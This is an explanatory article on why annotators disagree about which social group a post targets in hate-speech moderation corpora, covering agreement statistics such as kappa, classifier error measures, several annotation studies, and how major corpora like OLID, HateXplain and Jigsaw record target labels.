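# Annotator disagreement about target identity in content moderation datasets, and what classifiers learn from it

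## How a moderation dataset is built and how agreement is measured

Content moderation means screening posts on an online platform for breaches of its rules. Classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful", now do much of this screening. A classifier learns from a corpus, a collection of posts labelled by people called annotators. Many corpora have two labels for each post. The hate label records whether the post is hateful, abusive or toxic under the corpus's own definition, and the target label records which social group, if any, the post attacks or is about. Annotators disagree about both labels, and whoever builds the corpus has to turn their disagreements into data a classifier can learn from.

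Platforms rely heavily on automation in 2026. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them without human review, according to a Social Media Today report on the company's own disclosure. Its moderation staff for the region had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, AI tools were handling about half of content review by June, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta plans to raise that share to more than 90% by the end of the year, but only for specific content formats (*Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, The News International, 2026). Meta (2026) said in March that people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled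 accounts. The TikTok and Meta figures cover all kinds of violations, including scams, so the automated share for hate speech alone may be quite different.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's AI moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports Meta's response that, in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Counting mistakes requires a correct answer for each post, but for hate speech that answer is a human judgement, and other people may have judged the same post differently.

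### From a post to a removal decision

Suppose someone comments under a local news story that the families moving in around the new mosque only came for the benefits and should go home. The comment contains no slur and names no group. If it is abusive, the abuse is implicit, meaning that it relies on a stereotype instead of openly abusive words.

A research team first has to find this comment among millions, and few ordinary posts are hateful. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled tweets from a complete day of public Twitter posts in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful, on average across eight languages. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about 29 hateful ones, which is very few to train on. Most teams therefore look where they expect to find hate. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025),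 in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 73 used keyword searches, 26 collected posts on particular pages or to particular accounts, and 25 collected posts by particular users. Many combined several methods. A search for slurs would miss the mosque comment, but a search for "mosque" would find it, along with a lot of harmless local news.

Annotation guidelines can be prescriptive, meaning that annotators apply a single definition, or descriptive, meaning that they give their own views and researchers treat the variation as information. Tonneau and colleagues used prescriptive guidelines. Three trained native speakers independently labelled each tweet as hate, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy of the time. A tweet counted as hate only if it attacked a protected group, such as one defined by religion, nationality or gender. Insults against anyone else counted as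 offensive. To check attention, the team hid four posts with known answers in every batch of 2,500, and annotators who missed them had to redo the batch.

Many datasets are built with less care. About half of the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined (69) documented no quality checks or described them unclearly, and 23 did not define hate speech. Thirteen used a single annotator per post for at least part of the work, so disagreement on those posts cannot be measured.

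Suppose three annotators read the mosque comment. Two mark it hateful, but one of them names Muslims as the target and the other names immigrants. The third marks it not hateful and sees no group under attack. The most common way to combine these answers is a majority vote, which 48 of the surveyed datasets used. The comment is labeled hateful by two votes to one, but it gets no target label because no answer about the target has more than one vote. The team can bring in another annotator (27 datasets did so when annotators disagreed), hold a meeting to settle it (8 datasets), or discard the post (9 datasets). Tonneau and colleagues had annotators discuss tweets that lacked a majority, and the lead author then reviewed every tweet that even one annotator had marked hateful. Alternatively, the team can use a soft label, which keeps the full distribution, in this case two thirds hateful and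 one third not.

The team then splits the corpus into training data, which includes most of the posts, and test data, which the team holds back until training is over. The split is usually random, but a team can also make a target-disjoint split, in which the groups targeted in the test set are absent from the training set.

The mosque comment is included in the training data. For each of thousands of posts, the program produces a score between 0 and 1, compares it with the label and adjusts its internal weights to narrow the gap. With a majority label, the target score for the comment is 1, the same as for a post that all three annotators found hateful. With a soft label, the target would be 0.67, the share of annotators who found the comment hateful.

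Later, another person writes that the people around a Hindu temple should go back where they belong. The classifier scores the new post at 0.70. A platform that removes everything above 0.5 deletes it, while one with a threshold of 0.8 leaves it up. Platforms can also use the classifier for triage, where it only ranks posts by score and human reviewers work down from the top of the list. A newer option is to have a large language model judge posts from a written policy, with no training on the corpus. The labelled posts then serve only to test the model. Platforms' internal practices are harder to know, and Wang and colleagues note that public datasets may not represent industry methods.

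### Three kinds of disagreement

Annotators had a target disagreement over the mosque comment, with votes split between Muslims, immigrants, and nobody in particular. A hate disagreement is a split over whether a post about a given group is hateful. Two annotators may both take the comment to be about Muslims, but one may still regard it as a crude complaint about housing policy. Judgments may also differ between in-group annotators, who belong to the targeted group, and out-group annotators, who do not. For example, Muslim annotators might mostly mark such comments hateful while other annotators mostly do not.

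Disagreement about the target is easily confused with disagreement about hate, because many definitions of hate depend on the target. Under the Twitter policy, an attack on a religion is hate, while an attack on a few unpopular neighbours is at most offensive. An annotator who thinks the comment is only about those families will vote "not hateful", even if they find it as harsh as the other annotators do. The corpus then records a disagreement about hate, although the annotators disagreed about the target.

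The order of the questions can hide disagreement about the target. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 54 datasets have hierarchical labels, and 43 of those start with a yes-or-no question, typically whether the post is hateful or abusive. If annotators are asked about the target only after answering "yes", those who answer "no" never record whom the post was about.

Comparing in-group and out-group annotators requires information about the annotators, which is often missing. Of the 135 datasets, 78 have no annotator demographics. Gender and age are available for 33 each, sexual orientation for six and political leaning for three. A published summary of the annotators' backgrounds is not enough for the comparison, because each label must be linked to the person who gave it.

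### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of posts on which two annotators gave the same label. It flatters them when one label is rare. Two people who both marked almost everything "not hateful" would agree nearly all the time, even if they picked their few hateful posts with a dice roll. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

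Expected agreement is the agreement annotators would reach by chance if each used every label at their usual rate but assigned the labels to posts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts, and each marks 10 as hateful, but only 5 of these are the same posts. They agree on 5 hateful posts and 85 that are not hateful, so observed agreement is 0.90. By chance, both would say "hateful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "not hateful" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Expected agreement is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

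If each annotator instead marks 50 posts hateful and they share 45 of them, they still agree on 90 posts out of 100, but expected agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Both cases have ten disagreements, but chance would produce 50 in the balanced case and only 18 in the rare one. Rare labels lower kappa because it measures disagreements relative to the number expected by chance.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa removes the effect by fixing expected agreement at one half for a two-way choice, regardless of how often the annotators used each label. The formula becomes twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.80 for both the first and second pairs of annotators. However, the adjusted score can be high even when annotators never agree on which posts are hateful, as with a third pair who each mark 5 posts hateful and never choose the same one.

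| Each marks hateful | Both mark hateful | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 50 of 100 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The third pair have no shared idea of what is hateful, but their adjusted score is as high as any other pair's because it counts the 90 posts that neither of them flagged as agreement. Ordinary kappa is heavily lowered by disagreement on rare labels, partly for a good reason. When two annotators use a rare label equally often, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's hateful posts that the other also marked hateful. If each annotator marks 0.29% of posts as hateful and they overlap on half of those, they agree on 99.7% of all posts but have a kappa of about 0.50.

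Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators and computes expected agreement from their pooled label rates. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also common in this literature, corrects for chance too and can be used when some annotators skipped posts. By a widely used convention, values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values between 0.61 and 0.80 as substantial, but the convention doesn't account for how rare the label is.

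Tonneau and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for the three-way choice between hate, offensive and neutral, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Their annotators also marked scams and adult content on part of the sample. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both, but kappa across languages averaged 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. The researchers attribute the low figure to scams being rare and harder to label consistently. Kappa alone cannot separate these two causes, so readers also need to know how often the label occurs.

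### Disagreement on a single post

Kappa describes a whole set of posts. To ask which posts divide people, researchers need a score for each one. Item disagreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the post different labels. If n1 annotators said "hateful" and n0 said "not hateful", it is

item disagreement = (n1 × n0) / number of annotator pairs

Three annotators form three pairs. A 2–1 vote, like the one on the mosque comment, gives an item disagreement of (2 × 1) / 3, or two thirds, because the dissenter disagrees with both of the others, who agree with each other. A unanimous vote gives 0. These are the only possible values with three annotators, so the measure is coarse. Five annotators form ten pairs, and a 4–1 vote scores 0.4 while a 3–2 vote scores 0.6. A 3–2 vote scores lower than a 2–1 vote even though it is closer, so item disagreement is hard to compare between corpora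 with different numbers of annotators. In a corpus where every post has the same number of annotators, average item disagreement equals 1 minus the observed agreement used in Fleiss' kappa.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Tests of a classifier compare its output with the recorded labels. A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags as hateful, and a false negative is a hateful post that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

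If a test set of 1,000 posts contains 100 hateful ones, and a classifier flags 120 posts, 80 of them correctly, it has made 40 false positives and 20 false negatives. Its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.73, and a low value of either one lowers it. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The harmless class has an F1 of 0.97 here, so macro F1 is about 0.85. A classifier that flagged nothing would classify 90% of the posts correctly, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47 because its F1 for the hateful class would be zero.

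Precision depends on how common hate is in the test data. The same classifier flags 80% of hateful posts and 4.4% of harmless ones. If 0.29% of 100,000 posts were hateful, it would catch 232 of the 290 hateful posts but wrongly flag about 4,400 others, and precision would fall to about 5%. Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold gave any classifier both high precision and high recall on their representative samples. Ranking worked better, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, so they recommend triage with human reviewers over automatic removal.

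All these measures treat the recorded label as the truth. If the mosque comment were in the test set, its 2–1 vote would make it hateful, and a classifier that labelled it not hateful would score a false negative. If one of the two annotators who voted hateful had voted the other way, the same output would have counted as correct. Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and those that a chosen standard would give, so the amount in a corpus depends on whose judgement serves as the standard.

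### The recurring corpora

Much of the research on these disagreements draws on a small number of English-language corpora.

- OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, holds about 14,000 tweets with labels for whether each is offensive, whether the offence has a target, and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else.
- AbuseEval consists of the OLID tweets with new labels for explicit abuse, implicit abuse or no abuse.
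- The Gab Hate Corpus contains about 27,000 posts from Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with the far right, with labels from at least three trained annotators per post for hate and for the kind of group under attack.
- Measuring Hate Speech is a corpus of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in which a statistical model combines each annotator's answers to ten questions into one continuous hate score, with the annotators' own identities on record.
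- HateXplain has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each with three annotators' choices between hateful, offensive and normal, their target labels, and the words they highlighted as reasons.
- Jigsaw Civil Comments, from a Google unit that builds moderation tools, comprises nearly two million comments from news sites, with toxicity given as the share of annotators who found a comment toxic and, for a subset, labels for the identities it mentions.

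## Why annotators disagree about which group a post targets

AbuseEval contains 798 tweets that its creators labelled as implicit abuse. In such tweets, readers often have to infer the target as well as the abuse. In *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) had five annotators relabel all 798 to identify those that attack a social group. The team wanted to test classifiers on more varied sentences than those in an earlier collection, in which a negative verb always followed the name of a group.

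People had already disagreed about the targets of these tweets. Crowd workers who labelled them for OLID marked 60 of the 798 as untargeted. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) introduced AbuseEval, in which a tweet is abusive only if it insults or offends a person or group. Parent and colleagues also require a human target, and their annotators labelled only 10 of the 798 tweets as not abusive. At least 50 of the tweets marked as untargeted in OLID therefore count as attacks on somebody in the newer labels.

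### Three questions about each tweet

The annotators first labeled each tweet as identity abuse (abuse of one or more identity groups), other abuse, or no abuse. For identity abuse, they then recorded whether the reference to the group was explicit (named in the tweet) or implicit (left for readers to infer). Finally, they wrote down the group or groups under attack. They had no fixed list to choose from, so they copied the name from the tweet where they could and otherwise supplied one themselves.

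Parent and colleagues define an identity group as people who share characteristics they identify with. This includes groups based on race, gender or nationality, as well as professions, political parties, political movements and the inhabitants of a city. It excludes companies and government agencies, because the people in them do not necessarily identify with the organisation.

| Target of the abuse | Identity abuse? |
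|---|---|
| Liberals, teachers, police officers | Yes |
| Donald Trump | No |
| Trump's supporters | Yes |
| The National Football League, Levi Strauss | No |
| The FBI, the National Rifle Association | No |
| Gun control | No |
| People who believe in gun control | Yes |
| The user whom the tweet addresses | No |

As the two rows on gun control show, the rules treat a tweet that calls the policy stupid as criticism of the policy, but one that calls its supporters stupid as identity abuse. Annotators also had to choose identity abuse when a group's name was used as an insulting adjective, as in "leftist dictatorship".

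### How far the five annotators agreed

The annotators worked in several cycles. Between cycles they refined the guidelines and discussed general problems, such as the border between identity abuse and other abuse, but not individual tweets. After the last cycle, Fleiss' kappa for the type of abuse was 0.540, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.521 to 0.560. If the annotators used the three labels about as often as the majority result suggests, any two of them agreed roughly three quarters of the time.

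By majority vote, the annotators labelled 395 tweets as identity abuse, 393 as other abuse and 10 as not abuse. They therefore agreed with AbuseEval that almost all the tweets were abusive, and judged that about half targeted an identity group. Majority counts leave out single votes for "no abuse", so they do not show how much of the disagreement was about the target and how much was about whether the tweets were abusive.

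Kappa was 0.591 (interval 0.572 to 0.611) for whether a tweet referred to the group explicitly or implicitly. By majority vote, 350 tweets had explicit references, 25 had implicit ones, and the question did not apply to 423. The explicit and implicit references total 375, 20 fewer than the 395 tweets labelled identity abuse, probably because of split votes. If two annotators choose "explicit", one chooses "implicit" and two choose "not applicable", most of them see identity abuse, but "explicit" only ties with "not applicable".

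The second kappa also partly measures the same agreement as the first. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of answers for every tweet, so "not applicable" presumably counts as an answer, and everyone who rejected identity abuse gave it automatically. With only 25 implicit references in the majority result, the figure is weak evidence that annotators can tell a named group from an implied one.

Parent and colleagues give no agreement figure for the name of the group. Their kappas measure how consistently the annotators decided that a group was under attack, not whether they had the same group in mind. Agreement on the names would be awkward to compute from free text, because someone would have to decide whether "Dems" and "Democrats" are the same answer, and how to score an annotator who lists two groups when another lists three. The team has published all five sets of answers, so other researchers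 could compute it.

All five annotators were undergraduates at one American university and native English speakers with a background in linguistics. Four were women. The five wrote the guidelines together, so people new to the guidelines might agree less. A group more varied in age or politics might also agree less, but the study did not test either possibility.

### Missing conversation

Many of the tweets that most divided the annotators needed more context. Parent and colleagues give three examples. One congratulates a woman on her "gun control", which takes concentration and a steady hand. Another thanks God that Americans will begin to see the truth about corruption in their government. The third mocks calls for more gun control on the grounds that it restrains only law-abiding people. Each tweet received at least one vote for identity abuse, one for other abuse and one for no abuse,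 with no clear majority. The five votes must have split 2–2–1, so eight of the ten annotator pairs disagreed.

All three tweets mention other users, so they were probably part of a conversation, but the annotators saw each tweet on its own. The team also deleted hashtags that a sentence did not need for its grammar. In its example, the team removed a hashtag calling for Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court from a tweet about Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused him of sexual assault. That tweet still names liberals, but in others a deleted hashtag may have been the best clue to the target.

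Caselli and colleagues' guidelines count a tweet as not abusive if nobody can interpret it without its context, so all 798 tweets in the abusive class had already seemed clear enough to someone. In a trial on 100 tweets, their three annotators all chose the same label for 63, with a kappa of 0.61. Sarcasm and missing context were among the main causes of disagreement. After discussion, the annotators labelled the same 100 tweets again and kappa rose to 0.86. The increase shows that they could settle their differences over tweets they had discussed, which is easier than agreeing on new ones.

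Annotators sometimes disagree even when they can see the conversation around a post. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, showed annotators the earlier comments in each Reddit thread and still found disagreement. In a thread mocking Pride month, after one user had called gay men degenerate, another asked why it was "degeneracy". Barbarestani and colleagues suggest that one annotator could read the question as an attack on gay people and another as a comment on social norms. Elsewhere, a user replied "Well, you tried" during a quarrel, which could be dismissive or encouraging.

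### Nicknames that readers must decode

Parent and colleagues count a nickname as an explicit reference to a group if it includes the group's usual name, easily separated from the rest and pronounced normally. "Libtard" and "dems" qualify. "Illegals", for immigrants, does not because the usual name is absent, and "demoncrats" does not because the pronunciation is changed. Some nicknames are ambiguous even in the guidelines, which list the target of "snowflake" as liberals or Democrats. "Communists" can be an exaggerated name for liberals or refer literally to communists.

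Other code words give an uninformed reader no hint that a group is involved. *Understanding Abuse* (2017), a typology of abusive language, gives examples in which "skypes" and "Google" replace slurs for Jews and African Americans, and others in which "them" refers to an ethnic group that the writer never names. An annotator who does not know the code sees a complaint about a technology company. Under Parent and colleagues' rules, that annotator would decide that the post is not identity abuse and never reach the question about the group, so a gap in knowledge would look like a disagreement about abuse.

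*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) describes a Persian corpus in which 35% of the hateful tweets do not name their target. One tweet refers to Zahhak, a tyrant from Persian literature, instead of naming the people it attacks. Another mocks "Hassan the key-maker", meaning the former president Hassan Rouhani, who had used a key as a campaign symbol. The three annotators had each lived in Iran for more than twenty years, but they did not always recognise the same allusions. Kappa was 0.43 for implicit hate that relied on cultural or historical references, compared with 0.55 for sarcasm and figurative language. These figures measure agreement on how writers conveyed the hate, but a reader who misses an allusion is likely to miss its target as well.

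### One person or a whole group

Insults to politicians often refer to a group the politician belongs to. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) describe a tweet that calls Clinton an old socialist millionaire and adds a sexist slur. One annotator chose gender as the target and another chose ideology. Parent and colleagues would probably reject both answers, because under their rules an attack on a single member of a group is not identity abuse. But Bokaei and colleagues list politicians as possible targets of political hate, so such an insult can count as hateful in their corpus.

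Barbarestani and colleagues gave famous individuals their own category, but annotators still disagreed about comments that mentioned them. One comment claimed that a statement by Hillary Clinton was not a slip. Some annotators considered the comment inappropriate targeting, while others considered it ordinary discussion of a public figure.

### A policy or its supporters

The rule about gun control is easy to apply when a tweet says plainly what it condemns. Sarcasm makes it harder, because a joke about a law may also be a joke about the people who want it. One sarcastic tweet in the trial by Caselli and colleagues proposed that gun control should consist of keeping one's firearms away from thieves and children. One annotator labelled it implicit abuse and the other two labelled it not abusive, but after discussion they settled on implicit abuse. The researchers found many cases where they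 could not clearly separate a negative opinion from implied abuse.

Annotators can understand every word of a tweet about gun control and still disagree about its target because they differ about the author's intention. One who thinks the tweet ridicules the policy sees no target, while one who thinks it ridicules the policy's supporters sees a political group. A more detailed rule about policies and people would not reveal which the author meant.

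### Several groups at once

The mosque comment in the previous section could target Muslims, immigrants or both. Annotators who may choose only one group can disagree even if they read the comment the same way. Parent and colleagues allow several answers, but only in certain cases. Their annotators record all three groups if a tweet attacks "Liberals, Democrats, and ANTIFA", but only liberals if it attacks "socialist, feminist liberals", because the guidelines tell them to leave out adjectives unless the adjective is itself the insult. An annotator who thinks the second tweet mainly attacks feminists has to decide whether that exception applies.

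Barbarestani and colleagues point out that a comment can also attack a person and a group at once. In one thread, a user answers an opponent with a homophobic slur, which insults both the opponent and gay people. Annotators could mark targets both inside and outside the conversation for the same comment. Among comments that both annotators in a pair thought had a target, agreement on whether the target was inside the conversation had a kappa of 0.65 for experts but only 0.14 for crowd workers.

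The tweets without a majority target in the dataset by Rahman and colleagues combine several of these problems. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet and chose a type of target, such as gender, race or religion, before they judged whether the tweet was hateful. For 86 of the tweets that a majority judged hateful, about one in eight, all three workers gave different answers about the target. In 83 of the 86, one worker answered "none" and the other two named different groups, as in the mosque example. In 35 of the 86, one worker chose gender and another chose something else, usually ideology or race.

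Rahman and colleagues consider the "none" answers a breach of their guidelines, under which a hateful tweet must have a target. However, a worker who voted "not hateful" could answer "none" without contradiction. The team had also discarded 274 tweets with inconsistent answers, so the "none" answers more likely came from these dissenting workers. If so, workers disagreed on nearly all the undecided tweets about both whether the tweet attacks any group and which group it attacks.

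### Agreement by target category

Barbarestani and colleagues come closest to measuring agreement on the group itself. After training and several rounds of discussion, three experts (the authors themselves) labelled 248 titles and comments from 39 threads in communities that Reddit had banned. Five crowd workers also labelled each thread, and nearly all the workers were British. On whether a comment inappropriately targets anyone, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.36 between pairs of crowd workers.

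They also computed kappa for each category of target. The last column below shows how many comments the average expert put in the category.

| Target category | Kappa, experts | Kappa, crowd | Comments per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.92 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| Race, ethnicity or nationality | 0.73 | 0.58 | 16.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.68 | 0.56 | 32.7 |
| Disability | 0.62 | 0.56 | 20.7 |
| Political affiliation | 0.62 | 0.50 | 13.7 |
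| Religion | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Gender | 0.57 | 0.42 | 24.3 |
| Famous individual | 0.45 | 0.46 | 9.3 |
| Other | 0.11 | 0.26 | 26.3 |

The figures for age and religion are based on so few comments that one changed vote could shift them a lot. The figures for sexual orientation and gender, and the very low agreement on "other", are each based on about 30 comments, which is still a small sample. When all three experts chose "other", the targets included people's social beliefs, bodies, addictions and socioeconomic status, none of which had its own category.

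These kappas cover only comments that both members of a pair judged to be targeting. If one expert thinks a comment attacks gay people and another thinks it attacks nobody, their disagreement lowers the kappa for targeting (0.58) but does not affect the kappa for sexual orientation (0.68). The category kappas would probably be lower if they included such cases, which made up nearly all the undecided targets in Rahman and colleagues' data.

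The Persian corpus is much larger, with 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022. Its three annotators were women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees, and they practised on 250 tweets before the main work. Bokaei and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 for whether a tweet is hateful, 0.60 for the target category and 0.58 for whether the target is implicit. The annotators could choose several of seven categories, but politics accounts for 76% of the hate.

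### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | What annotators decided | Annotators per post | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and colleagues | Identity abuse, other abuse or none | 5 students | 0.540 |
| Parent and colleagues | Explicit or implicit reference to the group | 5 students | 0.591 |
| Barbarestani and colleagues | Targeting or not | 3 experts | 0.58 |
| Barbarestani and colleagues | Targeting or not | 5 crowd workers | 0.36 |
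| Bokaei and colleagues | Hateful or not | 3 trained annotators | 0.69 |
| Bokaei and colleagues | Target category | 3 trained annotators | 0.60 |
| Bokaei and colleagues | Explicit or implicit target | 3 trained annotators | 0.58 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Hateful or not | 3 crowd workers | 0.16 |

The higher score for Persian tweets in this table does not mean that annotators agree better on targets in Persian tweets than in English ones. The 0.60 for Persian measures agreement on the choice among seven categories, while the 0.540 from Parent and colleagues measures agreement on whether any identity group is under attack. The categories also differ between corpora, and all 798 English tweets are implicit abuse, compared with 7% of the Persian hate.

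Rare labels lower kappa, so even figures for identical questions can mislead. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated images of animal-like and other humanised characters, two annotators agreed on whether an image was hateful in 96.0% of cases, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.562 because one answer was far more common than the other. The Reddit experts agreed on only about 79% of comments but had a slightly higher kappa of 0.58, because they used "targeting" and "not targeting" about equally often. Rahman and colleagues found 72% agreement and a kappa of 0.16, but the same labels scored 0.58 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to rare labels.

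The dominance of politics also lowers kappa in the Persian corpus. Bokaei and colleagues do not specify whether their agreement figure for targets covers all tweets or only hateful ones. If it covers only hateful tweets, and each has one category, two annotators who picked categories at random at the recorded rates would agree about 60% of the time. A kappa of 0.60 would then correspond to agreement on about 84% of tweets. With seven equally common categories, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.81.

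Kappa also changes with the set of labels. Two annotators labelled each clip in *MexHat* (2026), a corpus of Mexican Spanish videos, and their kappa was 0.416 with three broad classes and 0.514 with a finer set of labels. The material matters as well. Tonneau and colleagues used the same labels for each language, but their kappas varied widely between languages.

The gap between experts and crowd workers labeling Reddit threads is easier to interpret, because both groups answered the same questions about the same threads. But the experts had written the guidelines and discussed them over several rounds, while the crowd workers had only the written instructions and examples. The difference between 0.58 and 0.36 therefore reflects both expertise and practice at applying one team's definition. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a second group of experts the guidelines without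 the discussions.

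## How target labels differ between corpora

The three annotators of the mosque comment in the first section answered "Muslims", "immigrants" and "no group". Each corpus would record these answers differently. Under OLID's rules, two votes for "group" would make the comment an attack on a group, but the label would not show that the annotators disagreed about which one, because OLID does not name groups. HateXplain lists both Islam and refugees or immigrants, but a group needs two votes, so the comment would have no target. In Measuring Hate Speech, religion and national origin would each get a share of one third. Jigsaw's list includes Muslims but not immigrants, so the annotator who answered "immigrants" would have no suitable box to tick.

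### Five ways to record a target

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) mainly wanted OLID to separate insults against individuals, which they linked to cyberbullying, from insults against groups, which they linked to hate speech. Their paper, *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, defines a group as people who share an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, political affiliation, religion or "other common characteristic". Two crowd workers labelled each tweet, and a third did so if they disagreed at any of the three labelling levels, which happened for about 40% of tweets. The corpus has 2,507 tweets against individuals, 1,152 against groups and 430 against other targets, such as organisations or events. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) still uses these labels, although they cannot show whether a classifier detects insults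 against Muslims as well as insults against women.

Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, recorded only the kind of group attacked. The options were nationality or region, race or ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation, ideology, political identification, and mental or physical health. An attack on Jews and an attack on Muslims therefore get the same target label.

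Annotators for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus identified targets by judging whether a comment was "directed at or about" people with a given identity. They chose from eight kinds of identity and then from sub-groups, such as Black or Asian people under race. Supportive comments could also have targets, since the corpus's scale runs from calls for genocide to supportive speech. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of supportive speech in which the writer mentions being bisexual and offers to listen to anyone who needs a friend. Annotators could choose sexual orientation as the target of such a comment.

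For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers a list of 16 groups, plus "none" and "others". They counted a group as a post's target if at least two of the three workers who labeled the post chose it. They then kept only groups with at least 100 posts, which removed Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, men, heterosexual people and Indigenous people from the list. Researchers who rely on the final labels cannot check how well a classifier detects hate against Hindus, for example. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still takes its targets from the majority vote.

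Jigsaw's annotators marked which identities a comment refers to, whether or not it attacks them. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, collected these answers for about 450,000 comments. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) explains that the score for each identity is the share of annotators who chose it, so researchers using the data choose their own cut-off. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, converts the shares into majority labels. It also treats the identity labels as showing that a comment discloses someone's identity, although a comment can refer to a group without disclosing anyone's identity.

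| Corpus | Options | Several at once? | What the label means | Votes needed | On harmless posts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Individual, group or other | No | Who the tweet insults or threatens | Majority of two or three | No |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Eight kinds of group | Yes | Whom the post expresses hate towards | Majority of at least three | No |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Eight kinds of identity, with sub-groups | Yes | Whom the comment is directed at or about | Users decide | Yes |
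| HateXplain | 16 named groups, "none" and "others" | Yes | Whom the post attacks or mentions | Two of three | Yes |
| Jigsaw | Named identities in five categories | Yes | Whom the comment refers to | Users decide | Yes, on a subset |

All five corpora use fixed lists, although Measuring Hate Speech let annotators write in an answer under "other" for some identities. Parent and colleagues used free-text answers instead, as described in the previous section. A fixed list makes answers easy to count, but it also determines in advance what counts as a group. An attack on liberals is labeled as an attack on a group in OLID and as a political attack in Gab and Measuring Hate Speech. In HateXplain it can only be labeled "others", and Jigsaw has no political option. HateXplain also has no option for disabled people, while the other three corpora that name identities do.

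Wang and colleagues sorted their 135 datasets by the structure of all their labels, without counting target labels separately. Besides the 54 hierarchical datasets, 34 have a yes-or-no label, which cannot identify a target unless the whole corpus is about one group. In another 24, annotators must choose only one of several categories. Seven have several independent sets of labels, and only four let annotators apply any number of labels from a flat list. About 60% of the datasets' definitions of hate speech specify the basis for hate, such as an identity or group membership.

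New corpora keep introducing different target labels. In *Mapping Multiclass-Targeted Hate Speech in Online Discourse*, Kaddoura and Al-Kohlani (2026) relabelled an older corpus with subcategories of gender-based, racial, ethnic, religious and xenophobic hate. The resulting 5,455 texts have more detailed target labels, but combining them with the Gab corpus would require merging the subcategories again.

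### Harmless posts without a target

Gab's annotators named a target only if they considered a post hateful, so harmless posts about Ramadan and about football both have an empty target field. If a classifier flags the Ramadan post, researchers can count it as a false positive, but they can't tell from the target field that it is about a religious group. They therefore can't use the target labels to calculate a group's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts about the group that a classifier flags.

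Researchers can still compare false negatives across targets because the hateful posts have target labels. On Gab, they could find that a classifier misses more hate about nationality than about religion, but they could not use the labels to find out whether it also removes more harmless posts about religion. A classifier that flagged every post containing the word "Muslim" would have excellent recall for hate that names Muslims, and researchers could not measure the harm to ordinary Muslim users from the target labels.

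Jigsaw's labels make it possible to compare a classifier's false positive rates across identity groups. Borkan and colleagues report 10,997 comments that refer to homosexuality, of which 28.4% are toxic. A classifier that flagged 790 of the about 7,900 non-toxic comments would have a false positive rate of 10% for this group.

Borkan and colleagues also offer a measure that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random toxic comment that does not mention a group gets a higher score than a random harmless comment that does. A low value means that a threshold suited to other comments would flag many harmless comments that mention the group. This measure, too, requires identity labels on harmless comments.

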